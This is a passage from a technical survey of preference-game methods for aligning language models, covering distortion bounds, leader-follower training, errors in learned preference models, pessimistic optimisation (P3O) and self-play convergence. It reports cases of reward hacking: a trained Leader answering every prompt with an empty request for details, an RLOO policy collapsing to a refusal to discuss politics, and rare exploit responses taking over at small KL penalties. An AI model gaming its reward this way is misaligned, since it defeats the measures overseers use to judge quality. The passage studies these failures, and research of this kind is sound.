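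This inconsistency gives information about how strong users' preferences are. Suppose 51% of users get utility 1 from the case for the rent cap and 0.9 from the balanced answer, while the other 49% get 0 and 0.9 respectively. If everyone always chose their favorite, the case for the cap would win 51 to 49. At β = 5 it wins only 32% of comparisons, because its supporters choose almost at random and its opponents hardly ever pick it. At β = 50 it wins 50.7%.

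Gölz and colleagues measure a method by its distortion. For each population, they divide the highest average utility any policy could reach by the average utility of the trained policy. The distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations. Any limit on KL divergence from the reference policy applies to both policies.

The proof for the equilibrium is short. Let π be the equilibrium policy and π° the policy with the highest average utility. Since π° is one of the rivals that π might face, π wins at least half the time against it. The remaining step turns this win rate into a statement about utilities, by bounding the S-shaped curve σ with straight lines. Above zero the curve lies under its tangent, which has slope 1/4, and below zero it lies under the chord from −β to 0. Together these give, for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

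σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·u − (σ(β) − 1/2)·v.

Now let u be a user's utility for a response from π and v the same user's utility for a response from π°, and average over users and responses. The left side is the win rate of π minus one half, which is at least zero. Writing U for average utility, this leaves

U(π°)/U(π) ≤ (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 5 the bound is 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933, or about 2.53, so the equilibrium policy reaches at least 39% of the best possible average utility. Gölz and colleagues describe the equilibrium policy as hedging because it must do reasonably well against every policy, including the best one, whichever that turns out to be.

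No method can guarantee less distortion from one comparison per user, even with unlimited users. For example, suppose β = 5 and 2.5% of users get utility 1 from a special response and 0 from every other response. The remaining users get 0 from the special response and 0.01 from every other. Every pair of responses then splits 50 to 50. The special response has an average utility of 0.0247 and each of the others about 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53, but the data look the same whichever response is special. When there are many responses, any method will therefore almost always miss the special one.

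Reward maximization has weaker guarantees:

| | Equilibrium training | Reward maximization |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) | between about β (for large β) and the square of the equilibrium bound |
| No KL limit, β = 5 | 2.53 | between 3.5 and 6.4 |
| With a KL limit | same as without | can grow exponentially in β, or without any bound |

The exponential case involves three responses, a, b and c. Most users get utility 1 from c, 1/β from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Because c appears in the comparison data about e^β times as often as a or b, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on their results against c. Both usually lose, but the minority's votes can lift b's win rate slightly above a's, so b gets the higher score. If the reference policy almost never produces c and the KL limit keeps it rare, the choice is between a and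 b, and the score maximizer moves to b, which is worthless to nearly everyone. The equilibrium instead depends on the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins.

Researchers dispute how often this would happen in practice. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. If developers clip extreme rewards and draw the compared responses from the reference policy, the distortion of reward maximization grows only in proportion to β, which is optimal up to a constant factor. Many developers collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, so the equilibrium's advantage may be modest for them.

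### What the guarantee leaves out

The analysis treats one prompt at a time and assumes the data determine the win rate of every pair of responses to it. With finite data, the guarantee has an error term that becomes small only when the number of comparisons is large relative to 1/m², where m is the probability of the rarest response in the data. A prompt with just 1,000 equally common responses would need well over a million comparisons. A real preference model has to generalize from other prompts and can be badly wrong about responses missing from its data. The proof does not cover hedging against such errors.

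The ratio also depends on where the zero point of utility is set. If even the worst response gave every user a utility of 0.5, every policy would achieve at least half the maximum, whatever the value of β.

A policy can also do well on average while serving one group badly, because, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, the guarantee does not extend to subgroups. They propose a policy that takes a user's group memberships as input and must at least tie any fixed policy within each group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, they trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility with held-out ratings. For the worst-off group, the best fixed policy had on average 1.28 times the utility of the ordinary equilibrium policy, but only 1.08 times that of the group-aware one. Both ratios are far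 below the theoretical worst cases.

### When the rival sees the response

In the standard game the rival can know the policy's probabilities but not which response it will draw, and this is the only reason why randomizing helps. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, remove it by letting the players move in turn. A policy called the Leader answers the prompt. A second policy, the Follower, receives the prompt and the Leader's response and writes its own, and the preference model compares the two. (The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Cai and colleagues list other leader-follower methods, such as one in which the language model leads and the reward model follows.)

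Without a penalty, the Follower answers each response y with the reply that beats it most often, so y has a fixed value, its win rate against that reply. A Leader that mixes responses gets the average of their values, which cannot exceed the value of the best one. The Leader can therefore hedge without mixing, by always giving the least exploitable response. Voting theorists call this the minimax rule.

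A cycle among three responses shows how much the order of moves matters. Suppose 45% of people rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest rival | C | A | B |
| Win rate against that rival | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Probability in the simultaneous equilibrium | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Probability for the Leader | 100% | 0% | 0% |

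The mixture from the simultaneous game wins 50% against any rival that cannot see its draw. If the rival can see the draw, the mixture wins only 35.5%, while always answering A wins 45%. This difference disappears when there is a Condorcet winner, because both games lead to that response.

With a KL penalty, the Leader's problem is close to ordinary reward maximization. Once the Follower's strategy is fixed, each response has a single score, its win rate against the Follower's reply, and the Leader maximizes the average score minus the penalty. The Leader no longer faces the cycle, and the variety in responses comes from the Follower instead.

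That variety can help individual users. If the three types of people are equally common, the simultaneous equilibrium gives A, B and C a third each, and a user who likes A best has a 56% chance of seeing it within two samples and 70% within three. If the Leader answers first and the Follower replies to each previous answer, the chances rise to 67% and 100%, because the Follower goes through the whole cycle.

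### Experiments with a Leader and a Follower

Pásztor and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They built the training judge from HelpSteer2, which contains 11,826 dialogues that people had rated on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They fitted one scalar reward model to each attribute, counting lower complexity and verbosity as better, and gave each model one vote. A response's probability of winning is its share of the five votes. These votes produced cycles among 20 sampled responses for 57% of prompts, although a cycle among the weaker responses does not rule out a Condorcet winner.

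They trained each method for 1,000 steps. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that maximized the average of the five scores, and Nash-MD aims for the regularized equilibrium. In their own method, one model plays both roles, and as the Follower it receives the first response with an instruction to improve it. The table gives win rates under the same judge that they used in training:

| | Against the original model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD |
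|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59% | – | 39% |
| Nash-MD | 72% | 61% | – |
| Leader | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| Follower | 80% | 66% | 59% |

The Follower leads partly because it gets a second attempt, but a second attempt is not enough without training. When Nash-MD received the same instruction to improve its own responses, the judge preferred the new version only 49% of the time.

The Leader and Nash-MD were about equally exploitable. The Follower's replies beat the Leader's responses 61% of the time and Nash-MD's 60%, so the results do not show that the Leader learned to be hard to exploit. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Leader, since the Follower had trained only against the Leader's responses. With larger models, the Leader did worse. Nash-MD beat it 62% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 64% at 3 billion, while the Follower and Nash-MD were nearly even.

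The evidence for variety is better. Another test used one of the five attributes to simulate a user who saw up to five responses and kept the best. The opponent was the original model with the same number of samples. As the number of samples rose from one to five, the combined win rate of the Leader and Follower rose from 73.8% to 76.5%, with gains of about ten points or more on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Nash-MD fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. RLOO fell from 59.4% to 33.8% because it had collapsed to a single reply, an apology for being unable to discuss politics.

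The Leader could collapse too. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where both roles had equal weight in the loss, the Leader beat the original model 85% of the time while answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. These requests varied in wording but hardly in content. This behavior is better described as an exploit than as extreme caution. Short, simple replies do well on two of the five attributes, and the models for the other three (helpfulness, correctness and coherence) may have been too weak to outweigh those two. They agreed with the human ratings on only 59 to 61% of held-out comparisons.

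A larger run started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. A different judge evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of pairwise comparisons. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the Leader and 45% for the Follower. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, the Leader improved from 67% to 72%, but the Follower scored only 62%. Most of that gap existed before training, since the starting model scored 60% when it had to improve a previous answer. The run was not compared with an equilibrium method, so it shows that the approach works at this scale but not whether moving in turn is better than moving simultaneously.

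### Which rivals count

The choice of rivals matters as much as the order of moves. Under a KL limit, the equilibrium policy only has to compete with policies that are also close to the reference policy. In the example with a, b and c, most people like c best, but no such rival can give it often, so the policy needs little protection against it.

In the usual game, each player also shows the user just one response. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, consider a model that shows k responses and lets the user choose. They prove that k samples from the ordinary equilibrium policy may win barely more than half the time against a rival that shows one response, however large k is. For example, if there is a Condorcet winner, the policy just repeats it.

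Their alternative is a game with k + 1 players, in which each player gives one response and receives a reward equal to the probability that the user picks its response over all the others. If every player uses the same policy and none can gain by changing, k samples from that policy win against any single response at least k/(k + 1) of the time. No method can guarantee more in general.

Suppose k = 2, 51% of users prefer answer X, 49% prefer answer Y, and users choose at random between identical copies. The ordinary equilibrium policy shows X twice and wins 51% of the time against a rival that offers Y. In the three-player game, the equilibrium policy gives X 53% of the time and Y 47%, and two samples from it win two thirds of the time against either answer. This variety lowers the win rate very little when the user sees only one response, since the mixture still wins 49.5% of the time against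 a rival that always gives X.

The order of moves makes no difference for this population because X is the Condorcet winner, and both the simultaneous equilibrium and the Leader always give X. Letting the user see a second response is enough to raise the minority's answer from 0% to 47%.

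## Equilibria of a preference model that is wrong

Developers do not know P(y ≻ y') for every pair of responses, so they fit a preference model P̂ to a limited set of comparisons and train the policy toward the equilibrium of the game that P̂ defines. Under P̂, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival, but how often people prefer its responses to a rival's depends on where P̂ is wrong.

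If P̂ is never off by more than ε on any pair, its equilibrium policy wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons against any rival under people's true preferences, because replacing P̂ with the truth changes an average win rate by at most ε. For example, if P̂ is always within 3 percentage points of the truth, the policy wins at least 47% of the time. But real preference models can be accurate on the kinds of responses in their data and badly wrong on other kinds, and a single large error can change the equilibrium completely.

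### False Condorcet winners

Suppose P̂ wrongly predicts that some response z would win a majority against every other response. Then z is a false Condorcet winner, and without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy always gives z, even if the predicted majorities are only 50.1%. If people actually prefer some other response to z 95% of the time, the policy loses 95% of its comparisons against a rival that gives that response.

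A single comparison can create such an error. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study the scalar version of the problem. In their example, the data cover a good response well but contain a bad response only once. If the true scores differ by one point, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the bad response a 27% chance of winning that comparison. They prove that in some cases with three responses and scores between 0 and 1, DPO and several related methods have at least a 10% chance of learning a policy whose average score is more than 0.15 below the best available. This holds however many comparisons the dataset contains, and it can happen even when the trained policy stays close to the initial model. A rare good response can also lose its only comparison, which can make a good initial model worse.

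The same accident can occur in a preference game. Suppose the data contain many comparisons between A and B but only one that involves C, in which C happens to beat A. A preference model that closely fits this label will predict that C beats A. If it also predicts that C beats B, a pair that is not in the data, C becomes a false Condorcet winner.

However, a false winner has to beat every other response under P̂, including the true Condorcet winner w if there is one. Shi and colleagues point out that if a learned model gets the direction of every majority right, the equilibrium policy always gives w, however wrong the percentages are. It is enough for P̂ to predict that w beats each other response, because errors in the remaining comparisons then have no effect on the unpenalized equilibrium.

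This gives the game an advantage over a fitted score. Suppose there are ten responses, and P̂ predicts that w beats each of the other nine 60% of the time and that an exploit beats the remaining eight 95% of the time. The exploit's average win rate is 89% and w's is 60%, so a score fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank the exploit first. The equilibrium policy still gives w, because P̂ predicts that w beats every other response, including the exploit.

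A single reversed majority can remove most of this protection. Suppose people prefer w to y 80% of the time, y to z 60% of the time, and w to z 55% of the time, but P̂ puts the last figure at 45%. P̂ then contains a cycle, with w beating y, y beating z, and z beating w. The equilibrium policy gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 22% for w, 11% for y and 67% for z. The policy therefore gives z most often, although people prefer both of the other responses to it. The damage is limited here because the reversed majority was narrow. People would prefer w to a response drawn from this policy only 57% of the time.

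### Small errors in a true cycle

When people's preferences form a cycle, an error that reverses a narrow majority can make the equilibrium jump to a single response. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) uses the following win probabilities in one of its experiments. Each entry is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

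| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| y2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| y3 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Now suppose a preference model gets everything right except the comparison between y1 and y2:

| Estimated P(y1 ≻ y2) | Equilibrium probabilities of y1, y2, y3 | True win rate against the strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 37.5%, 37.5%, 25% | 46% |
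| 0.55 (correct) | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 49%, 49%, 2% | 48% |
| 0.45 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 45% |

If the estimate is below one half, say 0.45, y2 beats both other responses, and the equilibrium policy always gives y2 instead of mixing. Yet its true worst-case win rate is only three points lower than with an estimate of 0.51. A small error can therefore change whether a policy randomizes while doing little harm to its performance. This also means that a trained policy that always gives the same response is weak evidence that people's preferences contain a Condorcet winner.

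Such reversals are not especially rare. With 250 comparisons between y1 and y2, y2 wins the majority about 5% of the time by chance.

### What bounded payoffs do to an exploit

Win rates cannot exceed one, which might seem to limit how much a policy can gain from an exploit. The regularized equilibrium lets us calculate the limit.

Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit e with probability one in a million. P̂ predicts that e always beats ordinary responses and that ordinary responses tie with each other. Let q be the probability that the policy gives e. An ordinary response ties with the policy's ordinary responses and loses to e, so its win rate against the policy is (1 − q)/2. The exploit beats the ordinary responses and ties with itself, so its win rate is (1 − q) + q/2. The difference is exactly 1/2, whatever q is. Putting this into the equilibrium formula π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y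 ≻ π*)/τ) gives the odds of the exploit:

π*(e)/(1 − π*(e)) ≈ 10⁻⁶·exp(1/(2τ)).

| τ | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 21% |
| 0.03 | 95% |
| 0.02 | above 99.99% |

The exploit has a probability of one half at τ = 1/(2·ln 10⁶), or about 0.036. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, this threshold would fall only to 0.024.

Self-play does not slow the policy's shift toward the exploit, because the difference in win rates does not depend on q. When the exploit is rare, it beats almost everything the opponent writes. Once it is common, it mostly ties, but ordinary responses then lose nearly every comparison, so the exploit's advantage is just as large. The game would resist the exploit only if some other response beat e under P̂.

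A scalar score has no such cap. If the exploit leads ordinary responses by Δ points, its odds are 10⁻⁶·exp(Δ/τ), which grow without limit as Δ grows. For a fair comparison, the penalties need to have the same effect on slight preferences. Near a tie, a lead of Δ points raises the win rate by about Δ/4, so τ = 0.05 in the game corresponds to τ = 0.2 with scores. At those values, the exploit's maximum gain in the game equals its gain in scalar training from a two-point lead, which means an 88% win rate. A five-point lead, or a 99.3% win rate, would give the exploit odds of about 72,000 to 1 in scalar training, but a probability of about 2% in the game.

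But this protection comes from the bounded payoff and does not require a game. If the policy maximizes its win rate against the fixed reference policy, the exploit's payoff is almost exactly 1 and that of ordinary responses is 1/2, so the odds are the same as before. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reach the same threshold in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, using scalar rewards between 0 and 1. In their example, a decent response has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 1/2. A worthless response has a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, so there is a good chance that it never appears in the data. If the fitted reward model happens to give it a reward of 1, it becomes more likely than the decent response once τ falls below 1/(2·ln n), which is again 0.036 for a million comparisons.

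Huang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is too weak and add a χ² penalty, which grows with the average of π(y)/μ(y) instead of the average of its logarithm. With payoffs of this size, a response can then become at most roughly 1 + 1/τ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At τ = 0.02 the exploit's probability stays below about 0.005%, whereas with the KL penalty alone the exploit ends up with most of the probability. The same limit also keeps an excellent response rare if it was rare under the reference policy.

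How much the cap on win rates helps in practice depends on τ, the KL coefficient. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* reports training runs with coefficients between about 0.0006 and 0.0025. At 0.0025 the factor exp(1/(2τ)) is about 10⁸⁷, so nearly any exploit that the reference policy could write would dominate at the exact equilibrium. Real runs stop long before that point and may never sample a very rare exploit, but in that case the short training protects the policy and the equilibrium objective contributes almost nothing.

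### Why data on the equilibrium policy are not enough

More comparisons would reduce the errors, but it matters which responses they include. Coverage is how well the comparison data include the responses that a policy or its rivals might produce.

With scalar rewards, data that cover one good policy well can be enough to learn a policy nearly as good. A cautious method can estimate the good policy's average score and assume low scores for responses it knows little about. Huang and colleagues prove that such coverage is not enough for general preferences. They construct two possible worlds in which the data come from the same policy. In each world, the data cover some equilibrium policy well, since no response is more than twice as likely under that equilibrium policy as in the data. Yet for any method and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in at least one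 of the worlds. They measure payoffs from −1 to 1, so some rival policy wins at least 53% of the time on average in that world.

The difficulty arises, for example, when the data contain only responses a and b, people split evenly between them, and a third response, c, never appears. In one possible world, 70% of people prefer a to c, and everyone prefers c to b. In another, a and b swap roles. Always answering a is an equilibrium in the first world and always answering b is one in the second, but the data look the same in both.

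A policy that gives a half the time and b half the time loses to c 65% of the time in either world. The best compromise gives a and b about 29% of the time each, and gives c, which is missing from the data, 43% of the time. Some rival still beats this compromise 59% of the time. More comparisons between a and b would not help, because the right choice depends on how each does against c.

To learn the equilibrium, then, the data must also show how the equilibrium policy's responses compare with those of its rivals. The usual sufficient condition, unilateral coverage, requires this for every possible rival. Huang and colleagues measure it with

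C = max of π(a)·π*(b) / (μ(a)·μ(b)) over all policies π and all responses a and b,

where π* is the equilibrium policy and μ, the reference policy, also generates the data. Because π can be a policy that always gives the rarest response, C is at least as large as one over that response's probability. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the equilibrium policy is at most twice as likely as the data to give any response, C can be two million. Their bound on the duality gap shrinks like C/√n, so it becomes informative only after more than C², or four trillion, comparisons.

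That bound is pessimistic, and the paper proves a better one for an iterative version of its χ² method. This bound requires the data to cover only one of the strongest rivals to the learned policy well, or one nearly as strong. The data can then omit many strange responses, as long as none of them would beat the policy by much more than the familiar responses do. Nobody can check this condition from the data alone.

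### Sampling more responses

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, solve the game without training the language model. Their method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses from a base model, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and computes the equilibrium of the resulting N-by-N table. They prove that with enough samples the duality gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the base model, and C is the largest coverage ratio of any policy, which equals one over the probability of the rarest response.

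They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose the base model gives each of K responses with equal probability, and the preference model P̂ predicts that y1 beats every other response by a small margin δ and that the others tie. In one possible world, y1 is best. In another, y2 beats y1 by δ, so P̂ is wrong about this one pair. A method that uses only P̂ has the same input in both worlds, so it does best by giving y1 half the time, which leaves a gap of δ in either world.

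Random sampling almost never produces this pair, so an error on it barely affects the average error. The pair accounts for 2 of the K² possible draws, which gives δ = εK/(2√2). With K = 1,000 responses and an average error ε of 0.04 percentage points, the gap δ is 14 points, so some rival wins 57% of the time. A preference model can therefore look almost perfect on ordinary pairs and still lead to the wrong equilibrium.

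Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with the best possible rate for scalar rewards, which is proportional to the reward error times the square root of the coverage of a single comparison policy. If both coverage numbers are 1,000, the scalar error is multiplied by about 32 and the game's by 1,000. The scalar guarantee is easier to achieve partly because it is weaker. It concerns the average score compared with one chosen policy and does not cover the strongest possible rival.

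In their experiments, Best-of-Nash with 64 samples per prompt raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.5%, as judged by a separate language model. The win rate rose steadily with the number of samples. This result does not conflict with the lower bound, because 64 samples have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit. It suggests that optimizing over a few dozen typical responses is fairly safe. The method also can't find good responses that the base model almost never writes.

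Another option is to collect new comparisons during training, so that the data follow the policy as it changes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* shows that this can fail too if the policy only compares its own responses. It studies INPO, a self-play method that updates the policy directly from such comparisons. For some preference games, if INPO draws n samples per round for T rounds and

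4n(T + 1) ≤ δ·exp(1/(4τ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the duality gap stays above a fixed constant in every round. For δ = 0.1, this allows a failure after about 6,700 samples at τ = 0.02 and after 1.8 billion at τ = 0.01. A small penalty permits a large change in the policy, but the policy has to come across an informative response before it can learn from it.

The paper's remedy is to train a second policy to find responses on which the current policy and some alternative could still disagree strongly, given the pairs collected so far. These responses then become opponents in new comparisons. With this method, the number of samples needed grows much more slowly as τ shrinks, although the theoretical version of the algorithm uses very large batches.

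The worst case seems far from typical. In the paper's runs, INPO improved a Llama model at τ = 0.0025, even though the theorem would allow it to fail at that value for longer than any run could last. Those runs also used a scalar reward model to pick winners, so the preferences could not form a cycle.

### A cautious policy that bets on the unknown

When new comparisons are not available, a policy can instead hedge against what the data leave open. Gupta and colleagues define a set of plausible preference functions, which are all those that fit the data almost as well as P̂ does. The pessimistic policy is the one with the best guaranteed win rate:

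max over π of min over π' and p of p(π ≻ π').

Here p ranges over the plausible preference functions, and both the rival π' and the function p are as unfavorable to π as possible.

With scalar rewards, pessimism makes a policy avoid unfamiliar responses, since a response missing from the data might have a very low score. In a preference game, pessimism can instead make the policy favor unfamiliar responses.

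Take three responses and no KL penalty. The data establish that y1 always beats y2, but y3 never appears, so its win rate against each of the others could be anything from 0 to 1. Let π1, π2 and π3 be the policy's probabilities. Two unfavorable cases limit what it can guarantee:

- The rival always gives y3, and y3 beats both other responses. The policy then wins only when it gives y3 itself and the tie goes its way, so its win rate is π3/2.
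- The rival always gives y1, and y1 beats y3. The win rate is then π1/2.

Since π1 and π3 add up to at most one, the policy can guarantee at most 1/4, which it does by giving y1 and y3 probability 1/2 each. So the pessimistic policy gives half its probability to a response that the data contain no information about.

It does this because the objective requires protection against every rival. Always answering y1 guarantees nothing, since y3 might beat it every time, and the only certain defense against y3 is to answer y3 as well and tie. The earlier example with the missing response c had a similar best compromise. The calculation is correct, but no developer would want the result. The model writes gibberish half the time in case people prefer it, which protects against a rival that may never exist. If y1 in fact always beats y3, a policy that always answers y1 beats the pessimistic policy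 75% of the time.

### Restricting the rival

Gupta and colleagues propose letting the rival use only responses that the data cover. In the example, the rival can then give only y1 or y2. Always answering y1 now guarantees a win rate of one half, and the policy has no reason to give y3.

A language model can write too many responses to list the covered ones, so the general definition applies to policies. Two policies count as covered if, on pairs of their responses, the squared disagreement between any two plausible preference functions is at most C times its size on pairs from the data. This includes every policy that is at most √C times as likely as the data to give any particular response. With C = 4, for example, a rival may give any response up to twice as often as it appears in the data.

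For the policy that solves this restricted problem, they prove that

P(π ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

for every covered rival π', where P is the true preference. The number ε is the largest average disagreement between two plausible preference functions on pairs from the data.

The proof compares the learned policy with the policy that would be the equilibrium among covered policies if the true preferences were known:

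1. Under the true preferences, that equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any covered rival.
2. Any plausible preference function nearly agrees with the truth on the data, and coverage limits how much more they can disagree on comparisons between covered policies. So the equilibrium policy wins almost half the time under every plausible function.
3. The learned policy has the best worst-case win rate, so its worst case is at least as good.
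4. The true preference function is itself plausible, so the learned policy's true win rate cannot be lower than its worst case.

Huang and colleagues show that this kind of guarantee is impossible against all rivals. It is possible here because it covers only some of them. If y3 is really the best response, the restricted policy in the example may lose to it every time, while the pessimistic policy would lose only 75% of the time.

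The guarantee also requires a very small ε. To guarantee a 45% win rate with C = 4, ε must be below 0.00016, so the plausible preference functions must agree to within 0.016 percentage points on average. (The factor of 2 in the bound is unnecessary, because the square of a difference between two probabilities is never larger than the difference itself, and removing it allows ε to be four times as large.) For realistic datasets, the theorem mainly explains why the restriction is sensible and does not guarantee a win rate for any particular model.

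### From the guarantee to P3O

Training a language model this way requires an objective that a computer can estimate from samples. Gupta and colleagues derive one in three steps and call the resulting algorithm P3O (pessimistic preference-based policy optimization).

They first replace the strict limit on the rival with a penalty. Let ν be the policy that generated the data. The payoff becomes

p(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π‖μ) + (1 − α)·τ·KL(π'‖μ) + α·τ·KL(π'‖ν).

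The rival minimizes this payoff, so the last two terms penalize it for moving away from μ and ν. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the data policy counts. At α = 0, the rival's only penalty is the usual one for moving away from the reference policy.

The rival's best choice then has an exact formula:

π'(y) ∝ μ(y)^(1−α)·ν(y)^α·exp(−p(π ≻ y)/τ).

It favors responses that π often loses to, provided that μ and ν make them reasonably likely. Substituting it back removes the rival from the problem and leaves

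−τ·log E[exp(−p(π ≻ y)/τ)] − τ·KL(π‖μ),

where the average runs over responses y drawn in proportion to μ(y)^(1−α)·ν(y)^α. The first term is a soft minimum, which is close to the ordinary average win rate when τ is large and close to the worst win rate when τ is small.

The logarithm of an average is hard to estimate without bias from a small batch of samples. P3O therefore compares π with a specific opponent, a slowly moving average of its own past versions blended with ν. The final objective is

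p(π ≻ opponent) − τ·KL(π‖μ) + λ·D(P̂, p).

The policy takes steps to raise this number, while the preference function p starts at P̂ and takes steps to lower it. D measures how far p has moved from P̂ on pairs from the data, and λ sets the price. (The paper prints the last term with a minus sign, but p would then gain by moving away from P̂, and the paper describes the term as keeping p close to it.)

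Using a specific opponent gives an upper bound on the soft minimum, up to terms that do not depend on π or p, and making that bound large does not necessarily make the soft minimum large. Suppose the policy wins 90% of the time against most responses but only 10% against one that makes up 1% of the mixture. At τ = 0.1 the soft minimum is 56%, but the average win rate against the mixture is 89%, which hides the weakness. Because P3O uses a specific opponent and replaces the strict limit with a penalty, the theorem does not apply to it.

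The moving preference function counteracts exploits. Changing p incurs a large penalty on familiar pairs but a small one on responses unlike any in the data, apart from side effects of changing a shared neural network. In the earlier example of the one-in-a-million exploit, if the opponent gives only ordinary responses, P̂ predicts that the exploit always wins. But if the data contain no evidence about the exploit, p can fall to zero. The exploit's odds then change from 10⁻⁶·exp(1/(2τ)) to 10⁻⁶·exp(−1/(2τ)), so a smaller τ now makes it rarer. A brilliant response of an unfamiliar kind would become rarer in the same way. P3O therefore hedges by staying with responses whose quality the data support, which is different from hedging by mixing.

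### A test with three responses

Gupta and colleagues tested the exact soft-minimum objective on games with three responses, small enough to solve by brute force. They varied the probability of y3 in the data from 0 to 20%, split the rest equally between y1 and y2, and drew 500 pairs, labeled using the true preferences. When y3 has a probability of 2%, only about ten of these pairs compare it with y1.

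For each dataset, they searched a grid of policies, rivals and plausible preference tables. They compared α = 0.1, α = 0 and the ordinary equilibrium of the fitted preferences, and measured each policy's worst true win rate against responses that made up at least 5% of the data. They repeated every setting with ten random seeds.

The objective with α = 0.1 did consistently well in the game with equilibrium probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and it helped most when the data contained almost no examples of y3. In eight other games, the true equilibrium probability of y3 ranged from 0 to 100%. When y3 was a good response, the ordinary equilibrium could do well with only a little data on y3, because it did not discount the few comparisons available. Gupta and colleagues describe α = 0.1 as a safe default for developers who don't know which case they face.

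The test favors that setting in two ways. The set of plausible preferences was just large enough to include the true ones, and a developer would have to know the true preferences to size it that way. Also, when y3 made up less than 5% of the data, the score did not count it as a rival, so the protection against y3 that the policy trained with α = 0 had did not raise its score.

The restriction at α = 0.1 is also very mild unless a response is entirely absent from the data. If y3 makes up 1% of the data, the penalty reduces the rival's starting weight on y3 by only about a third relative to y1 and y2. The paper's language-model runs set α to 0 because their data came from a policy similar to the reference policy. These runs therefore test the moving preference function but not the restriction on the rival.

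## Experiments on whether trained policies randomize or play safe

When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium policy mixes responses, but a training run produces a sequence of policies, none of which has to be close to that mixture.

### Why self-play circles the equilibrium

The simplest form of self-play changes each response's probability according to its win rate against the current policy:

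π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)).

Here π_t is the policy after t steps and η is the step size. In the earlier cycle, two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the policy starts close to the even mixture, training favors C when A is too common, then B, then A again. With η = 1, a full circle takes about 65 steps and leaves the policy about 35% further from the even mixture than when the circle began.

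The same thing happens whenever the equilibrium π* uses every response. Such an equilibrium wins exactly half the time against any policy, and in one step the distance to it changes by

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = log E[exp(η(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))],

where the average runs over responses y from π_t. These win rates average exactly one half, because a policy ties with itself. Since the exponential function curves upward, the right side is positive unless every response already wins half its comparisons. So every step moves the policy away from the equilibrium.

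The average of all past policies does converge. With a well-chosen step size, no single response would have done much better against the sequence of opponents than the policies did. The policies won exactly half the time, since each played against itself. Any response y therefore wins at most a fraction 1/2 + ε of the time on average against the sequence, and its win rate against the average policy is the same. Munos and colleagues note that ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps.

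### How Nash-MD makes the last policy converge

Nash-MD, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, aims for the regularized equilibrium and repeats two steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy μ. The blend is β_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ)·μ(y)^(ητ), so a larger τ pulls it closer to μ.
2. Improve on the blend, using the blend itself as the opponent: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ β_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ β_t)).

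The blending counteracts the outward drift. In the cycle above, with an even reference policy, η = 1 and τ = 0.01, each circle now ends about 30% closer to the even mixture. At τ = 0.0025 the pull is too weak for steps this large, and the policy still spirals outward unless the steps are smaller.

Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ)·KL(π*‖π_t) + 2η²,

where π* is now the regularized equilibrium. The blending shrinks the distance by the factor 1 − ητ, and the finite step adds back at most 2η². A constant step size could therefore leave a distance of up to 2η/τ. If the step size instead falls as η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the last policy satisfies

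KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

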